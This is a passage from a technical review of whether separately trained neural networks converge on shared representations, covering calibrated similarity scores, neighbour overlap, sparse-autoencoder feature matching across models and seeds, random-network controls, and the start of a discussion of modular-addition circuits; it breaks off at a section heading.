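Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues had. Before calibration, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Comparing language models with video encoders gave the same contrast.

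The agreement that survived calibration did not extend to distances, even short ones. A version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs showed no alignment after calibration. The researchers therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which they present as a refinement of the Platonic version. It holds that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near they are. Two models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not follow.

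### Whether the calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues, who defend the possibility of global convergence, object to calibrating the highest score over all layers because the score and the threshold may come from different pairs of layers. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.05, and another pair in the same models has a chance level of 0.40. The threshold for the maximum will be near 0.40, so the calibrated score is about 0.17. Calibrating the first pair alone would give about 0.47. If the layers with the most effective dimensions grow quickly as models get larger, the correction can hide a real trend.

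They measured the trend in CKA with language-model size in four families, as a rank correlation averaged over vision models:

| Language-model family | Raw trend | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score rose more than the largest chance level did. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that the question of global convergence "remains open".

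The objection is a good one, but it doesn't restore the original claim. Gröger's procedure still limits false positives correctly, though it is less good at measuring how agreement grows with size. The trends at fixed layers also depend on preprocessing. In BLOOMZ, the middle-layer trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours when Shi and colleagues prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, which includes clipping extreme values. With plain normalisation to unit length, a routine alternative, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92, so they are weak evidence in either direction. The families also contain only a few sizes each, three for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and width and depth grow together within them.

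### From a thousand captions to millions

With 1,024 inputs, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent of the set, and some of them may not be very close. A picture of a car might have another car as its neighbour only because the set contains few vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, asked what would happen with a larger set. The nearest neighbour might then be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model, so the neighbours would differ even though both are good matches.

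Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries and searched for their neighbours among as many as 15 million captioned images. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These figures are still far above chance, which also falls as the set grows. But pairs of models with the same kind of input, such as two language models or two vision models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. When they set k to 1 percent of the set, the agreement between image and text models was stable.

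The trend with capability followed the same pattern. Among a million items, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2's ten nearest neighbours noticeably better than weaker ones did, though they did for the nearest 1 percent. On this reading, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's calibration is agreement about broad categories.

Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed k tests shorter distances as the set grows, so at least part of the collapse comes from a change in what is being measured. They are right, and Koepke and colleagues say much the same, but some pairs of models pass the harder test. In Shi's measurements, doubling the evaluation set cut the overlap by about a third for vision–language pairs, about a seventh for pairs of vision models, and less than 1 percent for Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Image and text models do seem to organise fine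 detail differently, whereas language models that differ only in their seed organise it similarly.

Short captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so Koepke and colleagues also tried descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset sorted into categories. They measured how well two models agree on the ranking of all pairwise distances. This rank correlation was about 0.95 between vision models from the same family and 0.82 between vision models from two different families. Agreement between image and text models reached only 51 to 58 percent of the vision models' level and stopped improving once the captions were 100 to 250 words long. Image-text agreement reached 83 to 92 percent of the vision models' level when measured by CKA.

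CKA looks so much better because it depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. Three directions carried 80 percent of its weight in this comparison. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, the rank correlation between image and text models was 0.75, and restoring the rest lowered it to 0.55. The smaller directions contained structure that each model ordered consistently, so they were not just noise. Balestriero and LeCun's encoders had shown a similar pattern.

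The prediction that agreement would keep rising has had mixed results. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line relating capability to agreement in older models predicted newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than guessing the newer models' average. With measures closer to text prediction, the old trend partly continued. They used only one vision model, which may limit how high agreement can go, so the test does not rule out further convergence if both kinds of model improve.

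Their last objection is that Huh and colleagues matched each image with exactly one caption, although an image has many valid descriptions. When Koepke and colleagues added captions for each image, or images for each caption, the standard score fell even though the models had not changed. The drop comes from a fault in the score and is not evidence that the representations differ.

### Neighbours without distances

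Gröger and colleagues compared a local score based on lists of neighbours with global scores based on distances and similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that these scores differ in both the scale of the comparison and the kind of information compared. To separate the two, they used a global score that ignores distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

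This global score behaved like the local one. It remained significant after calibration for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.97. You et al. concluded that relational structure, meaning which inputs are linked to which, converges at both the local and global scales.

They then required the models to agree on distance as well. Each shared link counted for

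w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are the link's normalised lengths in the two models. Here τ sets how strict the test is. At τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by about 10 percent counts for a little over a third. The scores fell to 39 percent of their original value for neighbours and 35 percent for trees, and at τ = 0.01 both were below 6 percent. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores. It is more telling that the rise with model size also flattened, at both scales.

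The evidence for global structure is weaker than it appears. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88 percent of those the models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but no trend with size was established. The finding about distances is better supported, because Gröger's and You's groups reached it with different methods.

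Shi and colleagues tested whether the models' distances differ only by a simple distortion, such as one model compressing all its long distances. They fitted increasingly flexible curves from one model's distances to the other's. Allowing any order-preserving curve instead of a straight line explained a median of about 0.1 percent or less of the mismatch. The models therefore differ in which pairs are farther apart, not only in scale.

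### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation of why models might share neighbours but not distances. They suppose that each input has a small set of attributes, such as "animal", "outdoors" and "running", and that a model represents the input by adding up one vector for each:

f(x) = Σ mᵢ(x) aᵢ + noise

The sum runs over the attributes that x has, which depend only on the input and so are the same for every model. The vectors aᵢ and the strengths mᵢ(x) vary from model to model. If the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two inputs' representations depends almost entirely on the attributes the inputs share. Inputs with many attributes in common will then be neighbours in every good model, though the exact distances depend on each model's mᵢ(x).

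To test this, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of 30 representations from text, image and combined models, and compared the sparse features instead of the original activations. Overlap between neighbour lists usually went up, most clearly for models that take different kinds of input. Subtracting each model's average activation also raised the overlap for every pair, as expected if models differ partly by a constant offset. Among language models and text-embedding models, common English words aligned better than rare ones, in a pattern that fitted the usual statistical rule that error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. A feature that depends on rare inputs may therefore be harder to find in a second model, even if both models have learned something like it.

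The account also suggests that some of the rise in CKA with width could be genuine, although the chance baseline would still need subtracting. A wider model has room for its attribute vectors to be more nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less and the shared structure becomes clearer. Bangachev and colleagues found such a trend in their autoencoders' dictionaries but not in the raw activations.

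Results from astronomy make the role of sparse features less certain. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) compared representations from five families of image models, using the same objects photographed by two sky surveys. The average neighbour overlap was 0.022. Fitting a linear map from one set of activations to the other raised it to 0.042 on held-out objects, where chance was about 0.003. The same kind of map between sparse features reached only 0.033, so the autoencoders gave no advantage once a fitted map was available.

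In Hoy's study, the gain from using the map grew with model size in all five families. Overlap without the map grew less clearly, so larger models' representations became easier to translate without becoming much more alike. The maps were far from rotations and stretched some directions much more than others. A median of 4.8 percent of a map's directions produced 90 percent of the gain.

### Whether agreement shows that models represent reality

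Even a perfect similarity score would not show what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in an animal's brain usually occurs when it sees a dog, but sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", and the animal has made no mistake. A theory of representation has to explain why the state means "dog" and why it is an error when a horse causes it. Correlation between the state and the world can't explain this, and a similarity score only measures whether two models have similar patterns of correlation.

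Many philosophers answer Fodor by arguing that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for and how that use contributes to success. Landau and Keren argue that researchers would need evidence about function before concluding that converging models have recovered the structure of reality, and they suggest mechanistic interpretability as a way to get it. Without that evidence, the similarity scores are equally compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

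Huh and colleagues can accept some of this criticism. Their hypothesis concerns a statistical model of the events that produce the data, which is a weaker claim than one about reality itself. They also noted that different senses may capture different information, as touch conveys shape but not colour. But they compare their view to convergent realism, the idea that science is converging on the truth, and Landau and Keren criticise this stronger reading. The criticism also applies to single features, because a match between models does not show which label is right, as with sentiment and formality.

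### What a score implies about one feature

A high score, properly calibrated, is good evidence that two models share structure on average over the inputs tested, but poor evidence about any one direction. For example, two models might each have 768 uncorrelated directions of equal variance and match in all but one, where the second model encodes something unrelated. With enough inputs to make chance correlations negligible, their CKA is 767/768, or about 0.999. The score would be this high even if the direction that differs were the sentiment direction.

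Real activations make this worse, because a direction's weight in CKA grows with the square of its variance. A direction with a tenth of the leading direction's variance counts for about a hundredth as much. Many features that interest safety researchers, such as one that responds only to a secret phrase, would hardly vary on ordinary text. Neighbour lists have a similar limitation, because they depend on the whole activation vector and a minor feature rarely determines which inputs are closest.

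A low score is also only weak evidence against a feature. Two models could both encode sentiment along a clear direction and arrange everything else differently. Their representations could also differ by a linear map that stretches the space. This lowers CKA, but a researcher can fit the map and correct for it. A map that works well on average may still fail for a particular feature, since in Hoy's study most of the gain came from a few percent of the directions.

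Calibration shows only that the two sets of activations are related. Two models that share a quirk of their training data will easily score higher than they would with shuffled captions. Two networks with random weights may too, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in both, and untrained networks can even score higher than trained ones.

Similarity scores are even less direct evidence about circuits. CKA and neighbour overlap compare the activations at a layer, and two models can arrive at similar activations by different computations. The scores also involve no intervention, so they cannot show that later layers use what the models have in common. For language models, where neighbour overlap stays high even in large evaluation sets, a good score suggests that a search for a particular feature in the second model may succeed, but the researcher still has to find the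 feature there and test it.

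## Matching individual neurons and learned features

To learn whether a feature recurs, a researcher has to compare two models unit by unit, where a unit is a neuron or an entry in an SAE's dictionary. The usual method correlates each unit's responses with those of every unit in the other model on the same text, then keeps the best match. Li and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using photographs. The method doesn't need a map between the models because it compares when units respond, not the directions in which the models store the information.

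The highest of tens of thousands of correlations can be high by chance, so it should be compared with a baseline. The same is true of the highest similarity score over many pairs of layers.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. Such siblings should agree about as well as separately trained models ever do. Gurnee and colleagues recorded every neuron's response to 100 million tokens of text. For their baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the second model with random mixtures of those neurons, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer, and repeated the search. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other four models:

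excessᵢ = meanₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ(i, j′) ]

Here ρ(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of model m, and j′ is one of the random mixtures. A high excess means that the other models have a neuron like i, and that the random mixtures match it much less well. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that the cutoff was arbitrary.

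In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M and was 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. These universal neurons matched consistently across siblings. On average, a neuron's correlation with its best match was only about 0.1 higher in the sibling where it matched best than in the one where it matched worst.

Most of these neurons were easy to describe. The most common kind fires on one word or piece of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter on its own and second most strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. Universal neurons also tend to fire rarely but strongly and to have large weights. Training penalises large weights, so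 these neurons probably do something useful.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the model's output. Some neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium hardly favours any token over another. When the researchers set its activation to higher values, the model became less certain of the next token, but the ranking of the correct token barely changed. They found a similar neuron in GPT-2 small.

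Types of neuron recurred more widely than individual neurons did. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote sets of tokens become more common from about halfway through the network, but neurons that suppress sets of tokens outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters have much the same pattern. Counting only one-to-one matches would miss this similarity. The method also reports no match when the second model represents the same property across several neurons, so the low percentages are better evidence about how often neurons recur than about how often features do.

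### Why learned features might match better

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction across many neurons. Suppose two models both represent dogs, legal citations and French. One model might have a neuron that fires for dogs and legal citations, and the other a neuron that fires for dogs and French. These neurons would correlate only moderately, even though both models represent the same three things.

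Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would solve this problem by separating the features first. An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector h into a long list z consisting mostly of zeros, and a decoder, which uses z to rebuild the activations:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries to zero. The encoder determines when an entry is active, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the entry adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually call the entries features, although an entry may not correspond to any feature the model uses. They often judge the reconstruction by its explained variance, which is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect, 0 when it is no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative when it is worse.

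Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, used SAEs to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and carries information between tokens through a running state. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 entries at every layer of each model. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature at any layer.

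To interpret the result, they made two easier comparisons. One matched two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and the other matched two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. They also tried SAEs with random weights.

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
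| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | below 0.2 |

SAE features matched much better between Pythia and Mamba than individual neurons did. The neurons' average best correlation was only 0.291. More than 60 percent of Pythia's features matched about as well in Mamba as in the other Pythia model.

The table also shows how much the method itself affects the result. The Mamba comparison falls 0.319 short of a perfect correlation. Retraining the SAEs on the same language model accounts for 0.194 of that gap, a new seed for the model for another 0.081, and the change of architecture for only 0.044. This division is rough, partly because Mamba has twice as many layers to search, but retraining the SAEs clearly made more difference than changing the architecture.

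The best matches, with correlations near 1, were also mostly simple features that typically fire on single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when a feature and its match seemed to share a theme, because each responds more strongly to different examples of it. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A low correlation can therefore mean that a feature is complex, that it is noise, or that the other model lacks it, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

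### Matching the arrangement of features

Even if SAEs divide up the activations differently, the features they find might be arranged similarly. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested this. It paired features by their activations, then compared the directions of the paired features. The pairing doesn't use the directions, so agreement between them is additional evidence.

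Lan and colleagues matched each feature with its most correlated counterpart, then discarded pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. They kept a pair only if the two features shared a keyword among the five tokens that activate each most strongly, and they removed cases where several features matched the same one. These filters usually left 10 to 30 percent of the pairs.

They compared the surviving directions using two scores that rotation doesn't affect. SVCCA, the more permissive score, measures how well the two sets of directions correlate after the best linear transformation of each. RSA, which is stricter, compares the distances between features. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 when the researchers paired the features at random. RSA was 0.195, against less than 0.001 for random pairs. As with whole representations,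 the match between models was much weaker for distances than for the looser structure that SVCCA measures.

Groups of related features often agreed too. Between a layer of Pythia-70m and one of Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 with shuffled pairs. But 21 features for countries in two Gemma models had an SVCCA of 0.39, against 0.17 with shuffled pairs, and this difference was not statistically significant.

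This is good evidence that some features have similar relations in both models, but it covers only a selected minority of them. Lan and colleagues report that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably, perhaps because those pairs were bad matches. They also compared only models from the same developer, because the method requires a common tokenizer.

### Two SAEs on the same model

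Wang's comparison of two sets of SAEs on one model suggested a problem that Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed that set the initial weights. They then matched features between SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

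Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Features shared by more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a feature with a convincing description did not always appear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives "a pragmatically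 useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Because real features often fail to recur, the result implies that a missing match is only weak evidence that the second model lacks the feature. If an SAE would recover only 30 percent of the second model's features and never produces a false match, finding no match lowers the probability that the model has the feature from 50 percent to only 41 percent. The easiest way to estimate how reliably the method finds a feature is to train several SAEs on each model.

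The amount of instability depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and an older design that penalises large entries in z instead of keeping only the k largest. Wang and colleagues used the older design, which is one reason their SAEs appear more consistent. Another is that they measured correlated responses, while Paulo and Belrose compared directions and applied a cutoff.

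### Features that vary within a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the reliability of individual features by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counting how often each feature in one SAE had a counterpart in the others. They matched features using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 between decoder vectors. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but 52 percent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the SAEs were smaller than those on Llama and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

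Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable features from the reconstruction, taking four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones fire less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 percent of the unstable features and 11 percent of the stable ones, and phrases for 4 percent of the unstable features and 32 percent of the stable ones. GPT-5 was 88 percent accurate at predicting from the description alone whether a feature was stable.

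Together, the unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they spanned in one SAE approximated the one in another well, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with synthetic data that contain 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lie in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane that contains many features can be split into directions in many ways that reconstruct the data about equally well.

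On this account, two SAEs can learn different features that span the same subspace. A researcher who finds no match for such a feature in a second model could compare subspaces instead. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than in the synthetic case, because the unstable features span the equivalent of about 60 percent of the dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability arises in this way. More training did not remove the instability, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

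Pooling several SAEs helps more. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from independently trained SAEs, removed duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

An SAE's performance is weak evidence about whether its features are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstructions from the 5-million-token SAEs preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as those from the 500-million-token SAEs, and single features identified concepts about as accurately. But for one standard SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict one-to-one match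 in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29 percent of those learned from 50 million.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will converge on the same features as the data grow, if training reaches the best solution and only one set of features achieves it. Features crowded into a plane may violate the uniqueness condition, because several sets can do equally well.

### SAEs on untrained networks

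Matching also needs a check against networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, and they then tested how well a language model could use the description to tell which tokens activate the feature. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features from the trained and randomised versions scored about the same. For the smallest models, features from the randomised versions scored worse.

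The trained models' features nevertheless responded to a wider variety of tokens at deeper layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, while the randomised models' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, since any given word appears rarely, and that a random network may preserve it. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

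A feature could recur across networks even if training did not produce it. Two random networks could each have a feature for the word "in", and correlating activations would match them. This explanation is most plausible for very simple features, which Wang and colleagues found to match best.

Lan and colleagues responded by comparing SAEs on Pythia-70m with SAEs on a version of the model whose weights were random except for the token embeddings. Only about 1 percent of the feature pairs passed their filters, and those pairs had very low similarity. They took this as evidence that their main results reflect what the models have learned and not just the sparsity of text.

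The test is weaker than it seems. Its SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, about 1 percent of the training data for the public Pythia SAEs used in the main experiments. When Lan and colleagues used similar SAEs to compare trained models, just 2 to 4 percent of the pairs survived, so the drop to 1 percent in this test is modest. The test also compares a trained network with a random one, so it doesn't measure how well two random networks would match, which is the null baseline needed to assess recurrence.

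In a related control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed, although many features still had good descriptions. Measuring stability revealed a failure that the descriptions did not, but this experiment also used only one random network.

A language model can also be fully trained while its SAE learns very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values. One version froze the decoder vectors, another required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, and a third froze the encoder. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for locating known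 concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, making some features more common than others to resemble real data. Three designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while the fourth recovered 43 percent. All four mainly found the most common features. If SAEs on real models behave the same way, the features that recur across models will tend to be common ones, and a rare feature may fail to recur because neither model's SAE can find it.

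Matching features across SAE seeds would detect the most extreme of these cases. Two SAEs whose decoders are frozen at different random vectors would pass the usual tests, but almost none of their features would have a match in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But if both decoders were frozen at the same random vectors, every decoder vector would match perfectly.

### Universal features up to a rotation

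A shared starting point may explain a puzzling result from nine separately trained Pythia-70m models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an SAE on each model and compared the SAEs' decoder vectors without fitting a map. About 98 percent of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But when McCann applied one model's SAE to another model's activations, the explained variance was negative at most layers, averaging −2.11 at the worst layer.

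McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of models, using their activations on the same text. Once the activations were rotated, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as expected given that the residual stream is free to rotate. An SAE from one model therefore works on a sibling only after a correction for the rotation.

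The 98 percent figure is hard to reconcile with this. If two models differ by a random rotation, their features should too. In Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, a vector and its randomly rotated copy typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.05 of zero. Even the best of tens of thousands of unrelated candidates would reach only about 0.2, yet McCann's best matches averaged more than 0.9.

In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the same experiments, McCann attributes the contrast to the encoder and argues that decoder similarity alone is not enough to establish a match. That is sound advice, but it doesn't explain why the decoders agree. The SAEs may have started with identical weights, and their decoder vectors may have moved little during training. This is a guess, because the post does not say how the SAEs were initialised, but Korznikov and colleagues did observe decoder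 vectors staying close to their starting values. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. The developers told them that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, which may partly explain an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers.

The improvement after rotation may not show that the two models share individual features. McCann reports that an SAE's explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors that contain no real features, as long as they vary in the right directions by the right amounts. Much of the improvement might come from the rotation aligning those directions. To show that individual features are universal up to a rotation, a researcher would have to rotate each feature and check that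 it responds to the same tokens in the second model.

A more general map can also carry over a whole SAE. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) does this within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families, using SAEs from smaller models as starting points for SAEs on larger ones, which halved the training computation. However, any later match between the two SAEs would be partly due to the shared starting point. A separate test is needed to show whether the transferred features also steer the second model.

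### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

A researcher can train one dictionary on several models together, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with their crosscoder, instead of matching two dictionaries after training. Each entry has a separate direction in each model, so entry 500 is the same entry in every model by definition. But the dictionary's training may have forced the models to share that entry.

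*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) made this problem easier to study. The researchers trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The four tokenizers split text differently, so the researchers cut the text into stretches that begin and end at a token boundary in every model. Each model's encoder scores all the dictionary entries, and joint selection activates the entries with the highest combined scores in all four models. The active entries are therefore the same in every model, even if separate selection would have produced different ones.

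Ognev and colleagues therefore also selected entries separately for each model. They compared SharedSAE with SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary that they retrained on the same data. Under joint selection, an entry's activations in different models correlated more strongly in SPARC than in SharedSAE, but under separate selection they correlated more strongly in SharedSAE. Switching from joint to separate selection also reduced SPARC's explained variance for Gemma from 0.631 to 0.251. Much of the agreement in SPARC had come from the joint selection.

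SharedSAE holds up better because a single randomly chosen model selects the entries in half of its training steps. When each model selected entries alone, explained variance averaged 0.803, compared with 0.831 for SAEs trained on one model at a time. Correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as those for SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards. All four models used most entries about equally.

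Some of this agreement still comes from training, which rewards each model's entries for reconstructing the other models' activations. An encoder can learn to detect anything that its model's activations contain in a suitable form. If Qwen uses a feature and Llama doesn't, the shared dictionary can still give both models an entry for it, provided the feature can be inferred from Llama's activations. Agreement under joint training is therefore better evidence that the information is present in every model than that every model uses it.

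Ognev and colleagues point out that they never trained the entries to have the same meaning, yet a description written for all four models fitted each one about as well as descriptions of dedicated SAEs fitted their own models. The comparison covers only descriptions that passed a clarity test. The good fit is also partly a result of the training, since entries that fire on the same tokens tend to fit the same description. A stricter control would add a network with random weights to the group. Entries that it shared equally with the trained models would probably reflect the text more than anything the models had learned.

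Earlier shared dictionaries for vision models include Universal Sparse Autoencoders, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025. In each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model selects the dictionary entries, and every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's own activations from them. When Ognev and colleagues trained this design on their four language models, the tokens that most activated an entry matched across the models only for frequently used entries. Frequent features were also the easiest to recover in Korznikov's synthetic data, so a method for finding universal features will probably favour common ones.

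The choice of models can make sharing look more general than it is. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected five language models to a common activation space, in which one model's activations could almost always retrieve another's for the same text. They had screened the candidates by fitting a linear map from each one to a Llama model. The models they kept retrieved the right text at least 90 percent of the time, and the ones they rejected at most 5 percent. The results for the five chosen models therefore overstate how often two language models would fit into such a space.

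## Circuits reverse-engineered in many separately trained models

Two models can share features but compute with them differently. Checking this requires reverse-engineering each model's computation, which is rarely feasible for large models. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can test every possible input and know exactly what a correct solution must do.

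### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. One way to compute this is to turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and add the angles. Nine becomes 270 degrees and five becomes 150. They add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the angle for 2.

The method also works at 150 degrees per hour, so counting through all twelve hours goes round the circle five times. This number of trips is called the frequency. Nine is at 270 degrees again (1,350 minus three full turns) and five is at 30. Their sum is 300 degrees, the new angle for 2. Frequency 5 works because it gives all twelve hours different angles, whereas frequency 2 would put 1 and 7 at the same angle. If the modulus (the number at which counting starts again) is prime, as in most of the experiments, every frequency below it works.

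A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine. To add a and b, it gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle per step. The right answer scores 1, but at frequency 1 the next hour along scores 0.87, so a small error could tip the balance. If the network adds the scores from frequencies 1 and 5, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets only 1. Trained networks usually combine several frequencies in this way.

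Suppose one network uses only frequency 1 and another only frequency 5. They run the same algorithm, but across the twelve hours, a neuron that follows a cosine or sine wave in one network has zero correlation with any such neuron in the other. The CKA between their representations of the hours is exactly zero. The hours nearest 12 o'clock are 1 and 11 in one network, and 5 and 7 in the other. No linear map can turn one representation into the other, so a researcher who relied on similarity scores or matched neurons would conclude that the networks had nothing in common. The representations match only when each hour n is relabelled as 5n, wrapped around the clock.

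### Clock or pizza

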